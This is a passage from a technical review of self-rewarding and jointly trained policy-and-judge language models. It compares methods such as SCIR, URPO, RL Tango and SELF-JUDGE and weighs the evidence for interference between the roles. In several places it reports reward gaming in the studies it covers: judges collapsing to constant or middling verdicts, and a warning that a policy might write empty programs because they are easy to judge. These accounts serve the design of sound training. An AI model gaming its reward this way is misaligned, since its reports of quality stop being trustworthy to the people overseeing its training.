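SCIR, a method from Zhou and colleagues, trains the two judges to agree. Each judge estimates the probability that one answer is better than the other. When one judge is more than 70% confident, a consistency loss moves the other's estimate towards that judge's. The loss also favours confident estimates, because otherwise both judges could agree by settling at 50%. SCIR relabels the pairs with the current weights at every step, and DPO uses only the pairs on which the judges choose the same winner. The judge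 that labels the pairs therefore changes within each round as well as between rounds.

Three rounds of SCIR raised Mistral 7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.8% to 24.9%. Training with an external reward model raised it to 15.9%, while ordinary self-rewarding training with a prompted judge left it almost unchanged at 10.7%. For the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, the raw win rate was a misleading measure of progress under ordinary self-rewarding training. It rose from 26.1% to 28.4% between rounds 1 and 3, but the length-controlled rate fell from 26.7% to 24.0% as answers grew about 50% longer.

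The consistency loss explains only part of SCIR's advantage. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the third round without it, the win rate still rose from 18.5% to 22.7%, compared with 24.9% for the full method. SCIR also averages over four versions of the judging prompt and penalises long answers, and each helped a little.

Evidence on the judges is encouraging but harder to interpret. For the instruction-tuned model, accuracy on the RewardBench pairs where both judges agreed rose over the rounds with SCIR and fell with ordinary self-rewarding. But the judges agreed on different pairs in each round, so the test set changed somewhat. Agreement between two judges in the same network is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones. They can share a systematic error, and the consistency loss would then make both more confident in it.

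### When good and bad answers become alike

Self-rewarding can also stall because the chosen and rejected answers become more alike, which has little to do with the judge's accuracy. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini score the answers that Llama 3.1 8B chose and rejected in successive rounds. The gap between the chosen and rejected scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size. As the policy improved, its worst answers improved too, and the model's internal representations of chosen and rejected answers grew more similar.

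This weakens DPO because its update depends on the difference between two gradients:

update ∝ (1 − p) × [gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected)]

Here π is the policy's probability for an answer, and p is the probability the model already assigns, relative to its reference copy, to the chosen answer being better. If the answers are nearly the same, so are the gradients in the brackets, and they cancel. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that the length of the bracketed term is at most a constant times the distance between the two answers' internal representations. The proof assumes that answers can vary smoothly, which text can't do, and the constant may change during training. The bound makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show how quickly learning must stop.

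A poor judge could produce part of the same pattern. If the judge gets worse at finding the best and worst answers, the quality gap between its choices, as measured by GPT-4o-mini, will shrink even when the policy still writes answers of varied quality. The growing similarity of the representations suggests that the answers themselves are becoming more alike, but both causes may well operate together.

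The proposed remedy takes the rejected and chosen answers from different stages of training. The original model also writes answers, and if its lowest-scoring one scores below all of the current model's, that answer becomes the rejected one. A first DPO run on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model. The future model's answers replace the chosen ones where they score higher, and the current model then trains on the improved pairs. Each round needs two DPO runs, so the researchers compared two rounds of this method with four of ordinary self-rewarding.

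The method's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding training. Most of the gain came from the old rejected answers, which alone gave a win rate of 29.1% after four rounds of training. The current model still did all the scoring, so the method does nothing to stop the judge from drifting. But it gives the judge easier comparisons, which may make its errors less harmful.

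The same experiments compared the self-judge, which changed during training, with Auto-J, a family of external judges whose weights stayed fixed. In ordinary self-rewarding, the final win rate was 19.7% with the self-judge, 22.4% with the 6-billion-parameter Auto-J and 28.9% with the 13-billion-parameter one. Correcting for GPT-4's preference for long answers removed the larger judge's advantage, leaving 19.6% against 19.9% for the self-judge. Auto-J is a different model built specifically for judging, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of letting a judge change.

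### Live judges against frozen copies

Neither rising nor falling scores during training show that a judge has drifted. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B judge soon gave a policy much higher rewards, while a stronger judge's scores showed only limited improvement. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a judge marked 11% of rubric items as failed early in training, 3% when the reward peaked and 19% at the end. The paper attributes this to inconsistent verdicts on outputs of similar quality, but the outputs were also changing.

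Researchers can separate judge drift from changes in the policy by saving the answers and the judge from every round, then having every saved judge grade every set of answers. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents with rubrics, uses a similar approach to compare the policy as its own judge with GPT-5.4. It replays the judging requests from a single run, because two runs would also have produced different policies.

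In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) made the most direct comparison of a live judge with a frozen copy of the same language model. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with an online form of DPO, in which the model writes new answers throughout training. The judge describes what is missing from each answer, and the score is the similarity between that description and the answer, measured by a separate text-embedding model. The live judge used the current weights, while the frozen judge kept the original ones. They expected the live judge to make training less stable, because every change to the policy would also change the standard it was being trained to meet.

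Over training, the DPO loss fell by 0.0059 with the frozen judge, 0.0033 with the live one, and 0.0011 with one that chose at random. This fits their expectation, but a lower DPO loss means only that the policy has learned to reproduce the judge's preferences. A frozen judge applies the same standard throughout, so its preferences should be easier to learn whether or not they are correct. A live judge that was steadily improving could also produce a higher loss, since its later verdicts would contradict its earlier ones.

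Chen and Pan's image-generator experiment avoided this ambiguity by testing a live judge and a frozen one on the same labelled examples. A similar test for self-rewarding language models would run both judges for at least four rounds, since the decline Wu and colleagues observed began only in the third. It would also need human labels on answers from the later policies, since the judge has to grade those answers by then.

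## Does learning one role improve or damage the other?

In self-rewarding training, the judge's mistakes feed into the policy's reward, so if the policy gets worse, it is hard to tell whether shared weights or bad labels are the cause. An experiment can separate these causes by training one role on reliable labels, giving the other no reward, and measuring both. Any change in the unrewarded role then comes through the shared weights. Several groups have done this with language models, mostly in mathematics and programming, where answer keys or tests supply the labels.

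### One model, two kinds of training

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports the fullest set of runs, training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on a public collection of mathematics problems. In generation training, the model writes eight solutions to each of 128 problems, and GRPO rewards those whose final answer matches the answer key. In verification training, the model also writes solutions but gets no reward for them. A program marks them against the key. The model then sees a problem with one of its own answers and judges whether the answer is correct, and GRPO rewards only correct judgments. Each kind of training ran for 1,000 steps.

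A model can earn this reward without learning to judge. If 80% of the answers are right, a judge that always writes "correct" is right 80% of the time. The researchers therefore filled every batch with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a constant verdict earns only half the reward. They also discarded malformed and overlong answers, dropped problems on which every answer was wrong, and spread each batch over many problems. From 1,024 fresh solutions, they kept 128, and the model judged each one eight times. A verification step therefore needs about twice as many sampled responses as a generation step, so equal numbers of steps don't mean equal computation.

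### What learning to answer does to judging

In the judging test, every model marked the same solutions, which were written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Differences in the scores therefore come from the judges.

| Accuracy as a judge | Before training | After generation training | After verification training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
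| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Generation training changed judging accuracy by +0.4 and −4.6 points in the two smaller models and by +4.4 points in the 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers conclude that getting better at answering doesn't bring a matching improvement in judging. That fits the two smaller models, but the 7-billion-parameter model gained almost as much from generation training as from verification training, which raised its judging accuracy by 5.0 points.

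The loss at 3 billion would count as interference if it is real. The paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds, no error bars and no size for the judging test. If the test had 500 solutions, chance alone could move a single accuracy figure by about four points either way. The paper also omits the share of test solutions that are correct, so a change in how often a model writes "correct" could explain part of any gain or loss.

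Vision-language models show a more consistent decline. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four existing models made by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about images. On two benchmarks of judging, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 61.3, and the four trained models averaged 59.8, 57.2, 53.9 and 32.3. The lowest-scoring model had also learned to imitate another model's reasoning before its reinforcement learning, and such a low score may partly reflect trouble with the grading format. The four models also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the training lowered the scores.

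In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed both roles through training in creative writing, which has no answer key. They used public checkpoints of two 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the pretrained model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Each checkpoint wrote short stories and compared pairs of stories by the other family. Training made the writing more predictable. Measured with an outside model, the trained checkpoints' stories were less surprising per token than the pretrained model's, by 7.0% to 9.2% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr. Yet when the prompt asked which story was better, the trained judges showed no detectable shift towards predictable stories, though the data can't rule out a shift of about five percentage points on the pairs that differed most.

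Training did change the judges in other ways, making them more sensitive to length and display order. When asked which story was more creative, every trained judge failed a basic check that both pretrained models had passed. One Zephyr checkpoint preferred a scrambled version of a story to the original 87% of the time, though it passed the check when asked which story was better. Since training can evidently damage a judge's performance under one grading prompt but not another, a test of judge drift should use the exact prompt that supplies the reward.

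### What learning to judge does to answering

Results are more encouraging for the effect of learning to verify on generation. On six mathematics benchmarks, models of three sizes trained only to verify averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, while models of the same sizes trained only to generate averaged 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to verify used 1,152 tokens per problem, about a quarter of the 4,458 used by the one trained to generate.

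The main results include no scores for the untrained models, so they don't show how much generation training helped. If it helped only a little, matching it is not impressive. A side experiment with the smallest model suggests modest gains. On MATH500, a benchmark of 500 problems, a majority vote over 32 answers per problem scored 52.2% with the untrained model, 54.2% with the one trained to generate and 55.2% with the one trained to verify. Without an untrained baseline, it is also unclear whether the saving in tokens arose because verification training shortened the solutions or because generation training lengthened them.

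The researchers think that a model trained to verify detects its own errors while it is still solving a problem. To test this, they used GPT-4.1 to insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then had each model complete the solutions. The model trained to verify recovered from the mistakes significantly more often than the untrained model or the one trained to generate.

A simpler explanation is that judging an answer often means solving the problem. In the paper's notation, the model sees the question and the proposed answer but not the reasoning behind it, so the obvious way to reach a verdict is to solve the problem and compare results. GRPO then rewards the reasoning that leads to a correct verdict. Verification training would then be generation training with a noisier reward, because a model that gets the problem wrong can still correctly reject a wrong answer. If so,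 the benefit may not carry over to judging essays or advice, where the model can't compare an answer with its own solution.

Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replicated this result in programming with larger models. In *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, they trained five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters to rank their own programs. They sampled 64 programs per problem, ran them on tests, and formed groups of four that contained at least one success and one failure. The reward is the share of pairs, each with one working and one faulty program, that the model ranks correctly. With two of each, there are four such pairs, so ranking one pair incorrectly gives a reward of 0.75. The programs stay fixed throughout training, and the model never earns reward for writing one.

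After training, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 68.5% of recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, on the first attempt, up from 65.4%. That is a gain of roughly four problems out of about 131, although Jiao and colleagues averaged over ten repeats and found gains in all five models. They also report that the model's judging improved by 6.2 points in NDCG, a measure of ranking quality that gives most weight to the top places. But the trained model was ranking its own programs, which were better than the untrained model's. When it ranked the untrained model's programs, the gain was 3.6 points, which is a fairer measure of how much its judging improved.

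When Jiao and colleagues instead used supervised fine-tuning on the same ranking data, the model got better at judging but not at programming. They infer that the transfer from judging to programming depends on reinforcement learning from the model's own judgements. Imitating a ranking may require less of the reasoning that also helps in writing a program.

Training a model to judge answers can also improve its own answers on image tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to pick the better answer in 40,000 pairs written by other models and labeled by people or GPT models. Its average on nine image-reasoning benchmarks rose from 42.1 to 45.8. Prompting the untrained model to reason before answering raised it to 43.2, so the prompt may explain about a third of the gain. They then gave the same training to one of the models that had become worse judges after learning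 to answer. This reversed the damage, raising its judging score from 57.2 to 64.9, above the original model's 61.3, and its answers also improved slightly.

By contrast, *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found no improvement in writing programs after training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only to decide whether programs were correct. The model's average over several programming benchmarks went from 44.8 to 44.5, while ordinary training on writing programs raised it to 45.7. The problems came from the same collection that Jiao and colleagues used, and both groups used GRPO. But the *Critique-Coder* model judged another model's programs instead of its own, and it judged them one at a time instead of ranking them. The other model solved only 32.2% of the problems, so unless the training data were balanced, a critic that always answered "false" would have been right about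 two thirds of the time. Either difference could explain the weaker transfer, and no experiment has varied them separately.

### Both roles in every step, or in turns

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* also compares ways of training both roles. Mixed training optimises both objectives in each step. Staged training runs 400 steps of verification and then 600 of generation. Alternating training adds a verification phase after every few generation steps, using the answers from those steps.

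| Average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Verification only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Verification first, then generation | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating phases | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

At 7 billion parameters, mixing the two objectives did worse than training on generation alone, while alternating between them did better. The objectives seem to interfere when they share an update. But mixing beat generation alone by 0.9 points at one smaller size and tied with it at the other.

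Even the loss at 7 billion parameters depends on how the scores are averaged. Each benchmark counts equally, although MATH500 has 500 problems and AIME 2025 has 30. Mixing scored 8.3 points lower than generation alone on AIME 2025, or about two and a half problems, and 6.1 points lower on AMC 2023, another small set. It scored 2.6 points higher on MATH500 and 2.7 points higher on OlympiadBench, the two largest sets. If every problem counted equally, mixing would probably beat generation alone and roughly match alternating.

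Even if the differences are real, gradient conflict alone would not explain them. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, a step on one loss followed by a step on the other moves the weights to almost the same place as one step on the sum. Opposed gradients would therefore do about the same harm whether the losses are applied in turn or together.

With AdamW and gradient clipping, mixed steps and separate phases do produce different updates. In a mixed step, the role with larger gradients can crowd out the other, as Rao and Rachuri suspected in their image model. In separate phases, each role gets updates scaled to its own gradients. The researchers say the generation objective dominated earlier mixed methods, which fits this explanation, but they didn't measure gradients. Separate phases also allow a different amount of training for each role, which was part of the benefit of Phasic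 Policy Gradient in video games. The comparison covers only answering, so it doesn't show whether mixing made the judge worse.

Mixed training has done better in programming. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write programs and to score pairs of them in the same step. Training used eight sampled responses per problem. A model trained only to write used all eight for programs, while the joint model used four for programs and four for judgements. Despite writing half as many programs per problem, the joint model solved more problems on the first attempt, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 on CodeContests, a set of 165 competition problems. The writing-only model still did worse when it was trained for longer with fewer responses per problem. Training the joint model to judge fresh programs from its current policy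 also worked better than using a fixed set from the original model.

Singh and colleagues rewarded the judge only for scores within 0.2 of the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. Without this threshold, the judge learned to give every program a middling score, which is never badly wrong. They also warn that if the judge trains on pairs in which both programs are wrong, the policy may start writing empty programs, because these are easy to judge. To prevent this, they included at least one working program in every pair. Their formulas give the policy no direct credit for the judge's reward, so such a collapse would have to spread through the shared weights.

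The proportion of judging data also matters. Ruan and colleagues replaced different shares of their programming tasks with judging tasks, keeping the total constant and mixing both kinds in the same batches. The average score was 45.7 with no judging, 47.2 with 20%, 46.2 with 50% and 44.5 with judging alone. A 20% share also raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 49.8 to 51.5. The researchers chose checkpoints by their score on one of the reported benchmarks, which may inflate the results somewhat, but the 20% mixture matched or beat programming alone on all the other benchmarks too.

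The model got better at writing programs but still couldn't usefully judge its own work. Ruan and colleagues had the 4-billion-parameter model write ten programs per problem, critique each one 64 times and submit the one with the most favourable verdicts. This worked no better than submitting a single program. They suggest that practice in judging helps the model more with reasoning before it commits to an answer than with evaluating the answer afterwards.

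### Teaching both roles by supervised fine-tuning

All the successful mixtures above used reinforcement learning. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) instead used supervised fine-tuning to prepare a model for both roles. Its method, SELF-JUDGE, makes two training examples from each pair of answers in a human preference dataset. One teaches the model to write the preferred answer. The other shows the model both answers and teaches it to write "A" or "B" for the better one.

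Learning to answer slightly improved judging. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model agreed with human preferences on 66.5% of test pairs when trained only to judge, and on 68.3% when trained on both tasks. The gain was larger with 13 billion parameters, from 66.9% to 72.1%. However, the 13-billion baseline may be a conventional reward model rather than a judge, because Lee, Kim and colleagues elsewhere give the corresponding 7-billion figure for a reward model.

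Training the model to judge answers made its own answers worse, and more judging data made them worse still. With human preference data, the model trained only to answer won 24.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons against an older OpenAI model, while the model trained for both roles won 20.3%. The next table shows the results for UltraFeedback, a larger dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers and explained its ratings.

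| Training on UltraFeedback | Accuracy as a judge | Win rate as a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Not reported | 69.0% |
| Answers and overall judgements | 80.5% | 67.4% |
| Answers and separate judgements for each principle, such as honesty | 81.6% | 59.3% |
| The same, with written reasons | 84.0% | 65.7% |

AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so chance could easily explain the drop from 69.0% to 67.4%, but not the drop to 59.3%. Judging each principle separately raised the number of judging examples from about 57,000 to 203,000, or from half the training data to more than three quarters. Most of those examples teach the model to produce a single letter. Adding written reasons reversed most of the drop without removing any judging examples, which suggests that the one-letter format caused much of it. In the original self-rewarding experiment, judging examples included a justification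 and made up only a third of the data, and they did not visibly harm the model's answers.

Lee, Kim and colleagues then trained the model by DPO on pairs of its own answers. The win rate of the model trained on human preferences rose from 20.3% to 44.9% with a frozen copy of the starting model as judge, and to 42.4% with the current policy as a live judge. The frozen judge was also slightly ahead on a second benchmark, but with 805 questions and one run of each, a difference of 2.5 points is weak evidence against the live judge. With either judge, the policy gained far more from this stage than it had lost by learning to judge.

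### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

These experiments mostly score a judge by its verdicts, but some training methods also rely on its explanations. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that a network's ability to detect flaws can differ from its ability to explain them. They fine-tuned each model to summarise part of a text, to say whether a summary had a flaw and to describe the flaw. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the setting is a video game.

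To compare these abilities, they sampled two answers to a question and kept the one the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. The gain in quality over a single random answer measures how well the model detects flaws. They then selected again using the model's written critiques, with people judging whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. If selecting by detection gives better answers than selecting by critique, the model can detect flaws that it fails to explain.

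Detection did better than critiques on summaries and a logic puzzle, but worse on addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap changed little as models grew. Saunders and colleagues caution that a detector may rely on cues that aren't flaws, such as a writing style common among careless authors. Critiques get some help from the people who check them.

The experiment had no separately trained models for comparison, so it doesn't measure interference. It does show that joint training on the same weights can leave two closely related judging skills at different levels. DeepSeek later responded to a similar gap by giving its proof verifier a separate reward for explanations.

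## Does one set of weights do better or worse than two?

Practice at judging can improve a model's answers, but two networks, each trained for its own role, might do better. A clean test would train the shared network and the separate pair on the same data with the same amount of computation, and would either keep training the judge in both setups or freeze it in both. None of the comparisons published so far meets all these conditions, but several are still useful if the reader accounts for what else changed between the runs.

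### One model against a policy with a separate judge

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case for sharing weights. It trains one model as both "player" and "referee", using GRPO for everything. Each batch mixes three kinds of prompt. Maths and coding problems are checked automatically. In preference examples, the model scores several answers whose ranking is already known. Open-ended instructions have no answer key, so the model writes eight answers and scores them together in one grading prompt, and those scores become the rewards.

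For the preference examples, the reward is Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree:

reward = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Three answers make three pairs, so a judge that orders two pairs correctly and one incorrectly earns 1/3. Ties count as neither right nor wrong, so a judge that gives every answer full marks earns 0, the same as guessing would earn on average. This part of the training therefore doesn't reward leniency. Lu and colleagues leave out the open-ended instructions for the first 100 steps, so the model practises on known rankings before its own scores start to count.

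For comparison, a separate judge was trained to score answers in the same format, then frozen and used to reward a policy. Both arrangements started from the base version of Qwen2.5 7B. The single model scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, and the policy with a separate judge scored 42.24. On six mathematics benchmarks, the single model averaged 35.66 and the policy with a separate judge averaged 32.66.

A gap of 2.6 points on AlpacaEval is about 21 of its 805 instructions, which could be due to chance. But the single model also led by 2.5 to 5.3 points in three other comparisons, which started from a fine-tuned version of the same model, Qwen3 8B and a variant of Llama 3.1 8B. Its advantage in mathematics was less consistent, at 1.0 point with the Llama variant and close to zero with the other two.

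So URPO works as a whole, but shared weights are only one part of it. Its judge kept learning from known rankings and also trained on maths and code, while the separate judge trained only on preference data and then stayed frozen. A separate judge could have both advantages too. Any benefit the policy gets from training as a judge does require shared weights, but the experiment doesn't isolate that benefit.

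Lu and colleagues also varied the training data and tested most of the resulting judges on the answer pairs in RewardBench.

| Training | Judging (RewardBench) | Answering (AlpacaEval) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with a separate frozen judge | 83.55 | 42.24 | 32.66 |
| One model, all three kinds of data | Not reported | 44.84 | 35.66 |
| One model, no open-ended instructions | 85.15 | 31.43 | 35.03 |
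| One model, no maths or coding | 84.70 | 43.11 | 28.58 |
| One model, no preference examples | 62.39 | Not reported | Not reported |

The paper's headline judging score, 85.15, and its AlpacaEval score of 44.84 come from different models. The model that scored 85.15 on judging was trained without open-ended instructions and was a poor policy. It scored 31.43 on AlpacaEval, ten points below the base model's 41.61. Training on maths and judging evidently damaged ordinary answering, though it is unclear from these runs which of the two was responsible.

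The run without maths or coding is more informative because it has a score for each role, and its model beat the separate sets of weights in both. Maths practice therefore can't fully explain the better judging. As a policy, though, this model led by only 0.9 points, or about seven instructions.

Preference examples mattered far more than any of these differences. Without them, the judge scored 62.39, not much above the base model's 57.22. This supports Lu and colleagues' conclusion that a base model can't turn itself into a reliable judge using only its own scores.

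A separate judge can also learn while the policy trains. *RL Tango* (2025) describes a generator and a verifier that start from different 7-billion-parameter models and train in turn, with one training step for the verifier after every three for the generator. The verifier reads a solution to a maths problem and marks each step and the final answer. It earns reward when its final verdict agrees with the answer key. The generator earns reward for a correct answer, plus a smaller amount for solution steps the verifier approves, which shrinks during training. With GRPO, the generator averaged 46.1% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 37.0% when the answer key alone determined its reward.

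In a smaller experiment, the researchers tested whether the verifier had to keep learning. They used a toy task, joining the last letters of a list of words, with a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model for each role. Training both models produced the best generator. With a frozen verifier, the generator made no progress for the first 20 training steps and finished below one trained with no verifier at all. The frozen verifier was weak, and its inaccurate scores for individual steps misled the generator. A good part of URPO's advantage could therefore come from continuing to train the judge, whether or not it shares the policy's weights.

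*RL Tango* also reports a failure that would be easy to mistake for interference in a shared network, but the verifier had its own weights. Most of the generator's solutions were wrong early in training, so the verifier soon learned from these imbalanced examples to mark everything as incorrect. The researchers fixed the problem by giving more weight to whichever kind of solution, correct or incorrect, was rarer.

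### Shared weights against separate adapters

Adapters allow a closer comparison, because both arrangements can use the same base network and data. Huang, Du and Snoek (2026), in *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model in three roles. Given an image with a correct caption, the model changes one detail, such as turning four divers into five. Under another prompt, it judges whether the altered caption fits the image and explains the mismatch. It then repairs the caption and judges the repair.

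The model gets a reward for altering a caption when the verifier misses the error or rejects the repair. It gets a reward for repairing a caption when the verifier accepts the new one, with a bonus if the verdict has changed. It gets no reward for judging, so the verifier improves or declines only as a side effect of training the other roles.

In this case the model got better at checking whether a caption matches an image, and its average score on four groups of tests rose from 83.22 to 86.85. The verifier's approval earns the other roles a large reward, but accepting everything would gain little because the method, like GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward. The verifier did accept more repairs as training went on, and a separate check found that its verdicts had become 7.8 points more accurate. But on ViVerBench, another test of visual verification, the model's score fell from 55.2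 to 53.0.

When Huang and colleagues gave each role its own adapter, the average was 86.41, 0.44 lower than with shared weights. Three repeats of the shared run averaged 86.73, give or take 0.27, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. The result is also harder to interpret because judging earned no reward, so it isn't obvious how a verifier with its own adapter would have learned anything. Freezing the verifier lowered the average more, to 85.12 with a frozen copy of the original verifier and 86.07 with a frozen external one.

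Separate adapters did better in Park, Cho and Lee (2026), *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*. In their system for answering factual questions, a searcher looks up Wikipedia passages, and a generator either answers from them or replies "unknown". The generator earns reward for a correct answer when the passages are good enough, and for replying "unknown" when they aren't. The searcher earns reward when it finds good enough passages and the generator attempts an answer.

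The searcher and generator only partly correspond to a policy and its critic. The generator acts as a critic of the searcher when it replies "unknown", which cancels the searcher's reward. But it never grades its own answers, and it can't reward bad searching because the passages must also pass a check against the answer key.

Park and colleagues compared one adapter for both roles with two adapters, each half the size, so both setups had the same number of trainable weights. This makes the test fairer than the one by Santacroce and colleagues, where the totals differed.

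| Average accuracy on seven sets of questions | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter | 38.5% | 45.2% |
| One adapter for each role | 39.8% | 46.6% |
| One shared network, all weights trained | 42.3% | 47.2% |

The separate adapters finished ahead of the shared adapter on six of the seven sets with each model. In the Qwen3 training curves, the shared adapter was slightly ahead early on, then the separate adapters overtook it and the gap kept growing. Park and colleagues suggest that the roles help each other at first and interfere with each other once they need to specialise.

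That is plausible, but the runs also used different learning rates. With Qwen3, the shared adapter's rate was five times the separate searcher's. A higher rate could produce a fast start followed by weaker progress, even without any conflict between the roles. With Qwen2.5, the shared adapter's rate was ten times the rate used for both separate adapters. Separate adapters have the benefit of allowing a different rate for each role, but this isn't evidence that the roles' gradients oppose each other.

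In the last row of the table, one shared network with all its weights trained did better than two separate adapters, by 2.5 points with Qwen2.5 and 0.6 with Qwen3. Sharing may therefore do harm mainly when the part the roles share is small. Park and colleagues didn't train two complete networks, because they lacked the computing power, so separation might also help when all the weights are trained.

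The starting point may matter more than either choice. In another comparison, the model received a short round of supervised fine-tuning and special search tags before reinforcement learning. The score of the version with two adapters then rose from 39.8% to 44.5% with Qwen2.5, but fell from 46.6% to 46.1% with Qwen3.

### A case where joint training hurt both roles

*ACE-SQL* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the gradients of two roles conflict in one language model. The system turns questions into SQL database queries. A large database can have hundreds of columns, so the model first picks the columns a question needs and then writes a query using only those. Both roles use all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and GRPO trains them in the same step.

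A query earns reward if it returns the right result, and a choice of columns earns reward if it matches the set that has appeared most often in the model's recent successful queries. The query writer therefore helps set the standard for the column picker, a little as a judge would. But it doesn't grade the choices, and a query's success depends on the result from the database, so the system is a better test of whether training one network on two prompts can cause interference than of whether judging in particular does.

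Chen and colleagues counted how often the two roles' gradients had a negative cosine similarity, and found the proportion stayed high throughout training. This count doesn't measure how strongly the gradients opposed each other. Also, two unrelated, noisy gradients would have a negative cosine similarity about half the time. The accuracy scores are stronger evidence that something went wrong.

| Training | Whole task | Writing queries, given the right columns | Picking columns |
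|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 63.6% | 70.9% | 61.5% |
| Joint reinforcement learning without PCGrad | 63.2% | 69.2% | 60.7% |
| Joint reinforcement learning with PCGrad | 65.3% | 72.9% | 64.2% |

Reinforcement learning made the model slightly worse at both roles without PCGrad and better at both with PCGrad, which removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. The benchmark has 1,534 questions, so the 2.1-point gap on the whole task is about 32 questions. Chen and colleagues describe the run without PCGrad as a partial collapse caused by interference.

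However, conflicting gradients can't raise both roles' losses at once in a small step of plain gradient descent. If both roles really got worse, something else must have contributed, such as noisy updates, steps too large for the first-order estimate, or overfitting to the 2,913 training examples. PCGrad also changes how heavily each role counts, but the comparison includes neither a carefully tuned fixed weighting of the two losses nor a version with two networks.

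Chen and colleagues normally increase the query writer's influence from zero over the first quarter of training, while the standard for picking columns stabilizes. Even with PCGrad in place, giving the query writer full influence from the start lowered accuracy on the whole task to 64.5%.

They also tried giving the column picker partial credit instead of rewarding only an exact match. Accuracy on the whole task then fell to 62.1%, lower than before reinforcement learning, even though the model got slightly better at picking columns. For much of the run, the column picker's gradients were about twice as large as the query writer's. Rao and Rachuri suspected the same kind of imbalance in their image model. But partial credit may also have taught the model to pick incomplete sets of columns, which could explain part of the drop.

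### Reading the reward from the policy's own probabilities

The most complete form of sharing scores answers with the network's own probabilities, without a grading prompt or a second output. CREAM, for instance, scored an answer by how much more probable it had become since training began. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, call this an implicit reward model, and multiply the change in log probability by a fixed scale, β. An explicit reward model, the ordinary kind, has an output layer that scores the network's internal representation of the answer. Both kinds can start from the same language model and train on the same preference pairs with the same loss, yet earlier studies found that implicit ones tend to rank new answers less accurately.

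One possible explanation is the model's dual role. An implicit reward model can't raise an answer's score without also making that answer more likely, so it seems to have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. If writing is harder than checking, this should make the model worse at checking.

Razin and colleagues prove that this argument fails. A model can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ without its total probability of writing a correct answer growing by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). When δ and β are equal, that factor is about 2.7, so a model that writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts could learn to rank every answer correctly and still write a correct one fewer than three times in a billion.

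They then confirmed this with an experiment on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be extremely hard. After they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs of valid and invalid routes, the implicit reward model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time on new networks of points, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. The same implicit model produced no valid routes when used as a policy.

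The weakness they found instead is sensitivity to wording. At each position, the probabilities of all possible tokens add up to one, so training that makes one token more likely makes its competitors less likely. If the preferred answer begins with "Yes", a good answer that begins with "Certainly" may become less likely. An explicit reward model scores an answer from its internal representation, which tends to be similar for answers that mean the same thing.

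To test this, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on statements paired with four preferred answers that agreed and four rejected answers that disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit models had learned to prefer the wrong meaning almost always when the wording changed.

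That is an extreme case built to expose the problem. With ordinary preference data and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, implicit models were generally less accurate than explicit ones on paraphrased or translated answers. When the subject changed, for example from general chat to maths or code, they did about as well or better.

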